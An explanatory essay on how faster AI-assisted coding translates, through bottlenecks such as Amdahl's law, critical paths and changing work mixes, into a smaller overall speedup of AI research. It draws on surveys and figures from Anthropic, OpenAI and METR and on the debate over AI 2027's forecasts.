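# From faster tasks to faster AI research: how bottlenecks set the overall speedup

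## What is being sped up, and what counts as faster research?

AI research is the search for ways to make AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it themselves: they thought of an improvement, wrote the code to try it, ran the experiment and argued about the result. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, now give a good part of this work, especially coding, to their own AI systems. How much this speeds up research is a separate question, and published figures vary widely.

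Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published several measures of speedup. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. But when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported about 4 times the output they would have managed without AI. Estimates of the speedup in AI progress as a whole are closer to 2 times.

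These numbers do not contradict each other. Code, output and progress are different things, and a good deal of work lies between them.

### The path of one idea

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if the hardest mathematical texts came late in its training instead of being spread throughout. What has to happen before anyone uses a better model?

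*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, lists over sixty tasks in AI research and sorts them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. Epoch AI made its own list because O*NET's nearest entry to "AI researcher" contains items like "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

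A lab has more ideas than it can test, so somebody must first decide whether this one deserves people and machines. The researcher then designs a test, choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and how big a difference in scores would be convincing. Building means writing the program that reorders the texts, collecting the texts, and preparing the evaluation that will score the trained models. In the run phase, two small models train on a shared cluster of chips, one with the new order and one without, while somebody watches for broken machines and training that goes wrong. Managing large runs is a distinct skill, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

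The researcher then analyzes the result to check whether the gain was real, luck, or a bug in the evaluation. If the idea works on a small model, the researcher goes back to design to test it on a larger one. Eventually the researcher must communicate the finding by writing it up, having colleagues review the code and the numbers, and persuading the people responsible for the next model. The idea enters the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the model, only after these steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same path and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

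Faster coding mostly speeds up the build phase, though AI also helps in other phases. OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) by Epoch AI's phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, the agents were also producing notably more technical help and monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. These figures classify the text that agents generate and don't measure how much time anyone saved. The usual tests of AI ability don't provide this information either because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose among them.

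### From faster tasks to faster progress

It helps to keep four quantities apart.

The first is the *task speedup*, which is how many times faster one kind of task gets done with AI. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days, so counting eight-hour days, the task speedup is roughly 8 to 12.

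*Researcher uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. It depends on the speedup of each task and on the task's *time share*, the fraction of working time it took up before AI. For example, someone who debugs for one hour a week gains little from debugging ten times faster.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in models that comes from better methods and data, such as the reordered mathematics texts. The *algorithmic progress multiplier* is the rate of this progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. This can differ from researcher uplift because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The *overall progress multiplier* is the same ratio for all AI progress, including the progress labs make by training on more chips, which faster researchers don't directly speed up.

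Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the last two steps in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The starting point is a simple thought: if researchers worked X times faster and also had X times the computing power for experiments, research would go X times faster. Greenblatt then splits the credit between the two inputs, slightly in favour of people:

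$$\text{algorithmic progress multiplier} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

If experiment compute doesn't change, the second factor is 1, and an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic share speeds up, so the overall multiplier is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3.

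Greenblatt treats the constants as one person's judgement, and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, the same fourfold uplift would yield an overall multiplier of about 1.3 or about 2.1. Anthropic's published estimate at the time was far more conservative. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Greenblatt found very hard to believe. The disagreement has some practical importance because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was telling investors it might reach that threshold imminently, based on its expectations for future models.

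So even if the uplift really is fourfold, progress may not quite have doubled. The fourfold figure also may not be an uplift in this sense.

### What "4 times more productive" can mean

Greenblatt distinguishes four things people might mean by a gain in productivity. Suppose someone says that a lab of ten researchers is 4 times more productive with AI.

This might mean a *serial labour acceleration* of 4, also called a researcher uplift of 4. The lab would then do equally well without AI if all ten people worked 4 times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. A project of eight steps, each taking a researcher one week and depending on the result of the step before, would be finished in two weeks.

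It might instead mean a *parallel labour acceleration* of 4. AI would then help the lab as much as having forty researchers instead of ten, with the same spread of skills and the same knowledge of the company. Forty people can work on four times as many projects, but they can't speed up the eight-step project much, because each week's work depends on the previous week's result. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because somebody would still have to find, install and test each improvement. A parallel acceleration of 4 is therefore worth much less than a serial acceleration of 4.

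*Current work acceleration* is how much slower the lab would have been if it had done exactly what it did last week, without AI. This is probably the most natural way to understand the question, but it is misleading, because people chose last week's work knowing that AI would help with it. For example, one of the ten researchers works 40 hours. She spent 28 of them on her main experiments, which would have taken her 40 hours unaided. In the other 12, she had an agent build dashboards and small tools that would have taken her 120 hours. Without AI, her week's work would have needed 160 hours, so her current work acceleration is 4. But without AI, she would have skipped the dashboards and spent the week finishing her experiments. If the dashboards were worth as much to her as 20 hours of unaided experimental work, then AI raised the value of her week from 40 such hours to 60, and her serial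 labour acceleration is 1.5.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this gap in general terms using two ratios. Each divides the time a fixed list of tasks takes without AI by the time it takes with AI. The first uses the tasks people did before they had AI, and the second uses the tasks they do now. For the researcher above, the first ratio is 40/28, or about 1.4, and the second is 4. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the work always lies between the two, as 1.5 does here.

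The last notion is the *fraction of work done by AIs*. If AI does three quarters of the work, the people doing the rest do not necessarily get four times as much done. For example, if AI writes three quarters of a lab's code, but the engineers spend the time they save on explaining what they want and checking what they get, the lab produces no more than before. Anthropic's figures differ widely depending on what is counted. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. By September, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), Claude had a part in over 90% of the company's research and development, but led the work on only 26% of the tasks. Converting any of these percentages into an uplift requires much more information, and Greenblatt warns that an AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial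 acceleration.

### What the published figures count

The figure of 8 times refers to lines of code merged per engineer per day. That count was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

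The figure of 45 times compares the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 with the average for 2024, but it is unclear what counts as volume. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, noted that Anthropic did not say in the prospectus what a "contribution" is (it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes) or how much of the code went into use without human retouching. Engineers may have produced more than five times as much code in the third quarter as in the second, or the figures for the two quarters may count different things. The prospectus does not give enough detail to tell which.

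Both figures measure output per day, not task speedup. They count all code, including some for work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface. The fixes were useful, but the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a human four years, and no engineer would have spent that long on them.

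The figure of 4 times, by contrast, comes from people's own estimates. Anthropic describes it as respondents' output with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then using internally, compared with their output without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Taken literally, that wording excludes the dashboards and comes fairly close to a speedup on old tasks, but respondents may not have taken it literally. METR (2026), which describes the exercise as a Slack poll, suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, and so overestimate the speedup. Anthropic also expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the serial labour acceleration was much lower, about 1.55 times.

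METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, suggests how much the wording of a question can matter. When asked about speed, the median respondent reported a gain of 3 times. When the same people were asked about the value of their work in three different ways, the medians were between 1.4 and 2. Two of the value questions resemble Greenblatt's first two notions. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because people lose time when they divide work among them, but the answers were not clearly higher. I would not rely heavily on any of these numbers, and neither does METR, because people in its study of early 2025 overestimated the effect of AI on their task times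 by 40 percentage points on average.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that 8 times more code does not mean 8 times more research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) still concludes that coding agents alone have raised researcher uplift at Anthropic above 2, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree.

If a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding and then becomes eight times faster at it, the same coding takes thirty minutes instead of four hours. The task speedup is 8 and the time share is one half, but the researcher uplift also depends on what the researcher does with the three and a half hours freed.

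## How much does faster coding help if everything else takes as long as before?

The simplest assumption is that the researcher fills the freed hours with the same mix of work as before. Work that used to take her eight hours now takes four and a half, so her researcher uplift is 8 divided by 4.5, or about 1.78.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the underlying argument about computers in 1967. Some engineers hoped to make them much faster by dividing the work among many processors. Amdahl objected that part of the work has to run one step after another, and extra processors don't speed up that part. The formula now named after him applies to any fixed body of work.

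Suppose the work takes a time T without AI, and coding accounts for a share p of it. With AI, coding goes s times faster and everything else takes as long as before. The coding now takes pT/s and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With p = 1/2 and s = 8, this is 1/(1/2 + 1/16) = 16/9, the same 1.78.

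As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). For this researcher the ceiling is 2, and she is already close to it. If coding becomes sixteen times faster instead of eight, her uplift rises only to 1.88, and at eighty times faster it is 1.98. Once coding is fast, a modest time saving elsewhere helps more than another large speedup in coding. If she keeps the eightfold speedup and saves half an hour from the other four hours, her uplift reaches 2.

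AI usually helps with several tasks by different amounts. If task i took a share p_i of the old working time and now goes s_i times faster, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i/s_i}$$

Say the researcher's other four hours consist of two hours of analysis and writing, which AI makes twice as fast, and two hours of meetings and decisions, which it doesn't change. The old day's work now takes 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 hours, so the uplift is about 2.3. Averaging the three speedups, weighted by each task's share of the old day, would give 4.75, which is more than double the right answer. That average gives too little weight to slow tasks, which fill most of the new day. Meetings and decisions took a quarter of the old day but take over half of the new one.

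All of this assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, which can be checked. If the researcher spends her free hours on more of the same, she produces 1.78 times as much of everything, including code, even though she codes eight times faster. So if engineers at Anthropic now merge eight times as much code per day, they have probably changed what they work on. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In the forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads charts that OpenAI published in November as showing about eight times as much code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. With a fixed mix, the two would have risen together. Amdahl's law therefore gives how much faster people could do their old work, but it doesn't measure the value of the extra work they take on.

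### What share of research can AI speed up?

The table shows the researcher uplift for different time shares and task speedups.

| Share of old working time that AI speeds up | That work goes 2 times faster | 8 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.91 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.71 | 10 |

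The overall speedup depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, someone who spent three quarters of the week on it gains far more than someone who spent half. For someone who spent a tenth of the week coding, it hardly matters whether coding becomes twice as fast or instantaneous.

The 26% row corresponds to the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The weighting makes the index usable as a rough time share. If the weights reflect how long the work took before AI, the remaining 74% would limit the uplift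 to 1.35, even if Claude did its 26% instantly and needed no supervision.

That limit doesn't apply to everything AI does for Anthropic, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. But knowing that Claude had a part in over 90% of the work isn't enough to work out the uplift. The last row of the table shows that it could be 1.8 or 4.7, depending on how much faster the work goes.

Time shares are also getting harder to observe. OpenAI now lists where researchers allocate their time among the inputs to its research, but a breakdown from late 2026 describes people who already use agents all day. The formula needs the share from before AI. As OpenAI pointed out in September, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort as automation advances. In the running example, coding falls from 50% of working time to 11%, or half an hour out of four and a half. Anyone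 who puts 11% into the formula will conclude that the uplift is 1.11 instead of 1.78. To recover the old share p from a current share q, one has to scale the coding time back up:

$$p = \frac{sq}{(1-q) + sq}$$

This only works for someone who still does the same mix of work, and at the leading labs that may no longer be true.

The estimate also depends on whose time is averaged. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Suppose a team has two members, an engineer who used to code 90% of the time and a manager who coded 10% of the time. The engineer's uplift is 4.7 and the manager's is 1.1, so the average of their uplifts is 2.9 if they work independently. Using their average coding time of 50% instead would suggest an uplift of 1.78. If the engineer needs a decision from the manager at every step, the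 pair may work barely faster than before.

Coding's share of the work also depends on which activities are counted. When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about automation in 2024, it focused on the cycle of experiments: having ideas, designing tests, running them and analysing the results. People at a lab also create evaluations, assemble data and build the simulated environments in which models train, so coding's share of the experiment cycle may differ from its share of all the lab's work.

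Another approach is to run the formula backwards. If someone reports an uplift U, and coding is the only thing that became faster, coding must have taken up a share

$$p = \frac{1 - 1/U}{1 - 1/s}$$

of the old working time. The median answer of 4 in Anthropic's staff poll would require a coding share of 86% at an eightfold speedup, and at least 75% however fast the coding became. That seems too high for people who also choose ideas, watch training runs and argue about results. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for the serial labour acceleration requires about 41%. The medians of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked technical workers about the value of their work correspond to shares of 33% to 57%.

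OpenAI staff answered a different question, and their answers imply a similar result. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent of 101 would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is having no agents, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. That is a 1.67-fold gain, which would need a coding share of about 46%. The gain is closer to having more people work in parallel than to having each person work faster, so the true uplift could be lower.

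I would use these shares only to check whether the reported uplifts are plausible. The eightfold speedup is an assumption, and some of the gain surely came from help with tasks other than coding, which would make the real coding shares smaller. Still, an uplift between 1.4 and 2 fits an ordinary researcher's week much better than an uplift of 4.

### Saved hours and earlier results

So far, "time" has meant hours that people work. A lab also cares about when results arrive.

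As a made-up example, suppose a researcher tests the idea of moving the hardest mathematical texts to the end of training. The researcher spends two days on design and five on coding. The test models then train for ten days, and the researcher spends three more days analysing the result and writing it up. The project takes twenty days. The researcher works on ten of them and spends half of that time coding.

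If coding becomes eight times faster, the researcher's working time falls from 10 days to about 5.6, the same speedup of 1.78 as before. But the project still takes 15.6 days. The overall speedup is only 1.28 because coding, though half of the researcher's work, was a quarter of the schedule.

While the models train, the researcher can start another project, so over a year she might finish nearly 1.8 times as many projects, if the cluster has room for them. But a colleague who needs this particular result before starting the next experiment still has to wait almost as long as before, so research in which each step builds on the last speeds up by a factor closer to 1.28.

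Even that may be too optimistic. Suppose that while the researcher codes, a colleague spends four days collecting and checking the mathematical texts, and training can't begin until both have finished. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*, and its length determines when the project ends. Before AI, the critical path ran through the coding and took 2 + 5 + 10 + 3 = 20 days. With AI, the coding takes only five hours, so the critical path runs through the colleague's four days of work instead, and the project takes 2 + 4 + 10 + 3 = 19 days. An eightfold speedup in coding therefore speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.05.

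A small task on the critical path can also delay a project for much longer than the task itself takes. Suppose a researcher's experiment keeps crashing, and the team that could help next holds office hours in two days. The fix takes an hour of work, but the project is delayed by two days. If an agent finds the fault in ten minutes, the researcher saves less than an hour of work, but the project can resume two days sooner. OpenAI describes something similar, with staff finding agents very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell. OpenAI doesn't convert this into days saved, but a calculation based on working hours would miss most of the benefit.

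### "Coding" is many tasks

Using a single task speedup for coding is also a simplification. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate at research work without human help ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

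A rough model can convert an agent's success rate into a speedup. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. She spends fifteen minutes explaining the task and checking the result, and if the agent fails, she does the whole task herself from scratch. With a success rate of 79%, the task takes her 53 minutes on average, a speedup of 3.4. With a success rate of 25%, it takes her two and a half hours, a speedup of 1.2. Even if explaining and checking took no time, the speedups could not exceed 4.8 and 1.3. Amdahl's ceiling applies here too, because AI doesn't speed up the tasks that the agent fails.

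The model underestimates the speedup when a short correction rescues a failed attempt. This seems to happen often. In OpenAI's data up to July 2026, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The model overestimates the speedup when nobody notices that the agent has failed.

Suppose the running example's four hours of coding are split evenly between routine scripts, which become 20 times faster, and difficult serving code, which becomes 1.2 times faster. The scripts now take 6 minutes and the serving code takes 100, so the coding takes 1 hour 46 minutes in total. That is a speedup of about 2.3, and the researcher uplift is 1.39. Someone who timed one task of each kind and averaged the speedups would wrongly report that coding had become more than ten times faster.

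People also tend to delegate tasks that agents do well. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% in March. As The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks also changed, so better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise. A speedup measured on delegated tasks will usually be higher than the speedup across all the coding a researcher used to do.

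### The argument over AI 2027

The larger the speedup someone hopes for, the more Amdahl's law matters. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025, relied on very large speedups. Its authors defined a series of milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading lab does, much faster and more cheaply.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the whole job of the best human researcher, again faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
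- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human at AI research.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The authors' median estimates were that, without AI help or more computing power, people would need 3.4 years to get from the first milestone to the second, 19 more to reach the third and another 95 to reach the last. They estimated that AI would make research 5 times faster at the first milestone, 25 times at the second, 250 times at the third and 2,000 times at the last. Even if the speedup rose only at each milestone, the 117 years of research would take less than two.

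*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post written in response, argues that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. For a speedup of 25, the tasks that AI doesn't accelerate must have taken at most 4% of the old working time, or 96 minutes in a forty-hour week. The limit is less than ten minutes for a speedup of 250, and 72 seconds for 2,000.

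The critic thinks AI research is too varied for that. Besides designing and analysing experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try out models informally. In the comments, the critic gives a hypothetical example with 200 activities, each of which makes up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at another 40, but gives no real help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

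*AI 2027* anticipated the objection. It imagines an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, when that work takes 50% of researchers' time. It argues that research could still go more than twice as fast if the AI chooses much better experiments. Amdahl's law still holds, but it assumes a fixed amount of work, and better experiments reduce the amount needed. If the lab learns three times as much from each experiment, it needs a third as many for the same progress and spends a third as much time carrying them out.

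The critic accepted that this can happen with two factors, but denied that overall progress is simply the progress in each activity multiplied together. Better choices of experiment can't make up for every shortage elsewhere. The critic also expected AI to become good at running experiments well before it became good at choosing them. That order has held up fairly well, although the gap has narrowed. In interviews at OpenAI in late 2026, according to The Rundown AI, staff still criticised agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

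Greenblatt gave the most effective reply, which was that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the job of the best human researcher. If AI were still useless at ten important activities, it would not yet have reached that milestone. The definition already covers the slowest activity, so that activity affects when AI reaches the milestone, not how fast research goes afterwards.

Greenblatt also answered the example of 200 activities. If AI is only as good as people at the last ten but runs 30 times faster, the remaining 1% of the work takes a thirtieth of the time, and the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. The critic replied that speed doesn't help if quality is too low, since many fast AIs choosing bad experiments might achieve very little. That is true, but such AIs would not be superhuman researchers in *AI 2027*'s sense.

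Greenblatt thought that the need for computing power, rather than the variety of tasks, might be what limits the speedup of AI research. Greenblatt considered a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal and working on mathematics that needs no computers. Greenblatt expected this mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster, even though mathematicians also do many different things. If AI research would speed up less, the reason is that experiments need computing power, and an argument about the variety of tasks doesn't establish that.

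Another commenter asked whether Amdahl's law might even work in AI's favour. Suppose people do 200 activities in parallel, of which 199 take one year each and one takes 100 years. An AI half as good as people at the short activities and 100 times better at the long one would finish everything in two years instead of 100. This uses the critical path correctly. But the critic asked which activity in AI research holds up everything else that much, and the example is not much use without an answer.

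The critic had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title. Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2027*'s authors, explained that the milestones were meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at the labs do to make AI better at AI research, although Lifland preferred to treat data collection separately. The critic eventually agreed that the objection from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on this misunderstanding, and no longer expected the law to limit research once AI had reached the milestones.

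The critic still did not accept the forecast. If the milestones demand so much, the critic reasoned, AI should take longer to reach them, and 3.4 years of human work from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher now seemed short. The critic also still doubted that labs could achieve such speedups with limited computing power, data and human experts, and wanted someone to list everything that goes into producing a better model. Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks has since supplied part of this. Greenblatt thought *AI 2027*'s multipliers were too high and its estimates of human research time somewhat too long, and expected somewhat slower progress overall.

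I think Greenblatt was right about the later milestones, but the argument from definitions doesn't apply to the first one, the superhuman coder, which only has to be good at engineering. Greenblatt acknowledged this but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as one that does coding tasks 30 times faster than the lab's best engineer, and assigns it a fivefold speedup in research. If that research speedup came entirely from time saved on coding, coding would have to account for about 83% of the old working time. For researchers who spent half their time coding, a thirtyfold speedup in coding makes research 1.94 times as fast, and adding more coding agents can't raise that above 2. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would have to come from something other than saved hours, such as better code that leads to fewer wasted experiments.

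## What changes when researchers take on more work because it has become cheap?

People usually change their mix of work when part of it starts to take much less time. The researcher in the running example might repeat an analysis on twenty models instead of two, or build a tool that she would never have written by hand. Amdahl's law does not account for this extra work, and computer scientists argued over much the same omission in the 1980s.

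### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The team ran three physics simulations in which the steps that processors couldn't share took up 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. At those percentages, Amdahl's law would allow speedups of about 110 to 200, but the team measured 1,016 to 1,021.

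It got these results by running bigger simulations rather than running the old ones faster. Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps until the program takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so processors can share nearly all the extra work.

The same reasoning works for the researcher. Let q be coding's share of her working time after the change, and s the task speedup. In T hours she now codes for qT hours and does other things for (1 − q)T. Without AI, that much coding would have taken sqT hours, and the rest would have taken as long as it does now. So

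$$\text{scaled speedup} = \frac{sqT + (1-q)T}{T} = qs + (1-q)$$

If she still codes for half of her eight-hour day, but eight times as fast, she does coding in four hours that used to take 32. Including her other four hours of work, she now does in a day what used to take 36 hours, an overall speedup of 4.5 times.

Amdahl's law gives 1.78 for the same researcher, but the two formulas don't conflict. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that they are mathematically identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. Coding accounts for 32 of the 36 hours, or 89%, and using 89% instead of 50% in Amdahl's formula also gives 4.5. The results differ because 1.78 is the speedup on the work she used to do, while 4.5 is the speedup on the work she does now.

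### Why the gain in value lies in between

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the gain in the value of the researcher's work lies between the two figures if she divides her time well and if doubling everything she produces doubles its total value.

The value of the researcher's daily output must rise by a factor of at least 1.78, because with AI she could do 1.78 times as much of her old work. If she prefers a different mix, that mix must be worth at least as much. The factor can be at most 4.5, because what she now does in a day would have taken her 4.5 days without AI. Before AI, she could therefore have produced 1/4.5 of her new output each day. She chose her old mix instead, so an old day was worth at least 1/4.5 of a new one.

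Statisticians have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If they price the goods people used to buy, they miss the benefit of switching to whatever has become cheaper, but if they use the goods people buy now, they include things nobody would have bought at the old prices. The mathematics is also the same, and METR traces the result to Konüs's 1924 work on price indices.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, illustrates how far apart the two answers can be. If someone learned to turn lead into gold and the price of gold fell by 99%, people who used to spend almost nothing on gold would appear to gain almost nothing. But if they then spent 1% of their income on things made of gold, everything they now bought would have cost about twice their income at the old prices. They wouldn't be twice as rich, because they used to manage well with steel and bronze.

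The true gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for more of everything else. In one of METR's examples, the value of an engineer's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. With that formula, the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, however fast coding becomes. The table extends the example to other speedups.

| Task speedup in coding | Time saved on old work | Gain in value | Time saved on new work |
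|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 80 times | 1.98 | 8.94 | 40.5 |

The choice of measure makes little difference for a twofold speedup but a large difference for an eightfold one. The 2.83 depends entirely on the square root, which is an assumption made for convenience, not a finding about research. The figures in the last column have no upper limit.

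The range also depends on people allocating their time well. METR notes that people act on the speedup they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A researcher who wrongly believes that an agent saves her time could shift more of her day to coding and produce less than before. Even a choice that helps her could hurt the lab if her extra code takes up colleagues' time or her extra experiments use chips that others need.

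### Cheap tasks and Cadillac tasks

When something gets cheaper and people use more of it as a result, economists call the increase a *rebound effect*. For example, when a house becomes cheaper to heat, people keep it warmer and save less than they expected.

AI leads researchers to take on tasks that were previously not quite worth the time. Suppose a researcher could build several small tools, each taking eight hours by hand or one hour with AI. Before AI, she would build only those worth at least eight hours of her other work. Now she builds any worth more than an hour, so the tools she adds are worth between one and eight hours each. Each new tool appears to save seven hours, but she gains only its value minus the hour it took to build, which is between zero and seven hours. If the tools' values are spread evenly, the average gain is three and a half hours, half of the apparent saving.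 If most of the tools are worth only a little more than an hour, she gains almost nothing.

Cunningham compares this to making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but gains less than the full difference in price. METR now uses *Cadillac tasks* to mean work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a new model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months. Earlier tools had already made such apps faster to build, but he still hadn't built them, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

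Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that, on average, 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Examples included data dashboards, documentation and tests. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* counted only work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the average is rough.

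The same survey provides some evidence on where saved time goes. In almost every category of work, such as debugging, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Hours stayed nearly constant while the amount of work grew, roughly as Gustafson would have predicted. Although the average time fell slightly, some people spent much more time on tasks when Claude helped, often because they had to clean up its code.

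Anthropic's 800 bug fixes, which would have taken a person an estimated four years, are harder to value. Since the company had not assigned anyone to do this work, it presumably considered the fixes worth less than four years of an engineer's time. But Anthropic reports that they cut a class of errors a thousandfold. They might well have been worth six months of an engineer's time, which would be a very good return on the time spent supervising Claude but only an eighth of the apparent saving. The company may also have underestimated the problem or had nobody to spare, in which case we could infer little about the value of the fixes from its earlier neglect.

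### How far apart are speed and value in practice?

METR tried to measure time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical employees produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same successful results. METR instructed it to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents. To estimate the time people actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running.

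The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The employee with the highest figure, about 12, ran an average of more than two main agents at once and used Claude Code for over eleven hours on a typical active day. In one session, an agent evaluated 23 software tools in response to two short messages, which the model estimated would take a person thirteen hours. Someone working by hand would probably have evaluated far fewer tools.

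METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. When it checked the model against 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. Counting only windows with typing also leaves out time people spent reading an agent's output. And the figures include some work that would not have happened without AI. One employee reviewed eight sets of code changes and judged that 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated human time, were in this category. If that work were worth nothing, an apparent 4x time saving would shrink to about 2.1x.

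The figures also cover only the hours people spent with Claude Code, but Gustafson's formula can convert them to figures for the whole day. Assuming an eight-hour day in which everything else took as long as before, the other six employees' speedups range from 1.2 to 3.7 times, with most below 2. Since these are savings on new work, the gain in value was probably smaller. We can't conclude much about frontier labs from seven people at one organisation, but the example shows how a large time saving can produce a smaller gain in productivity.

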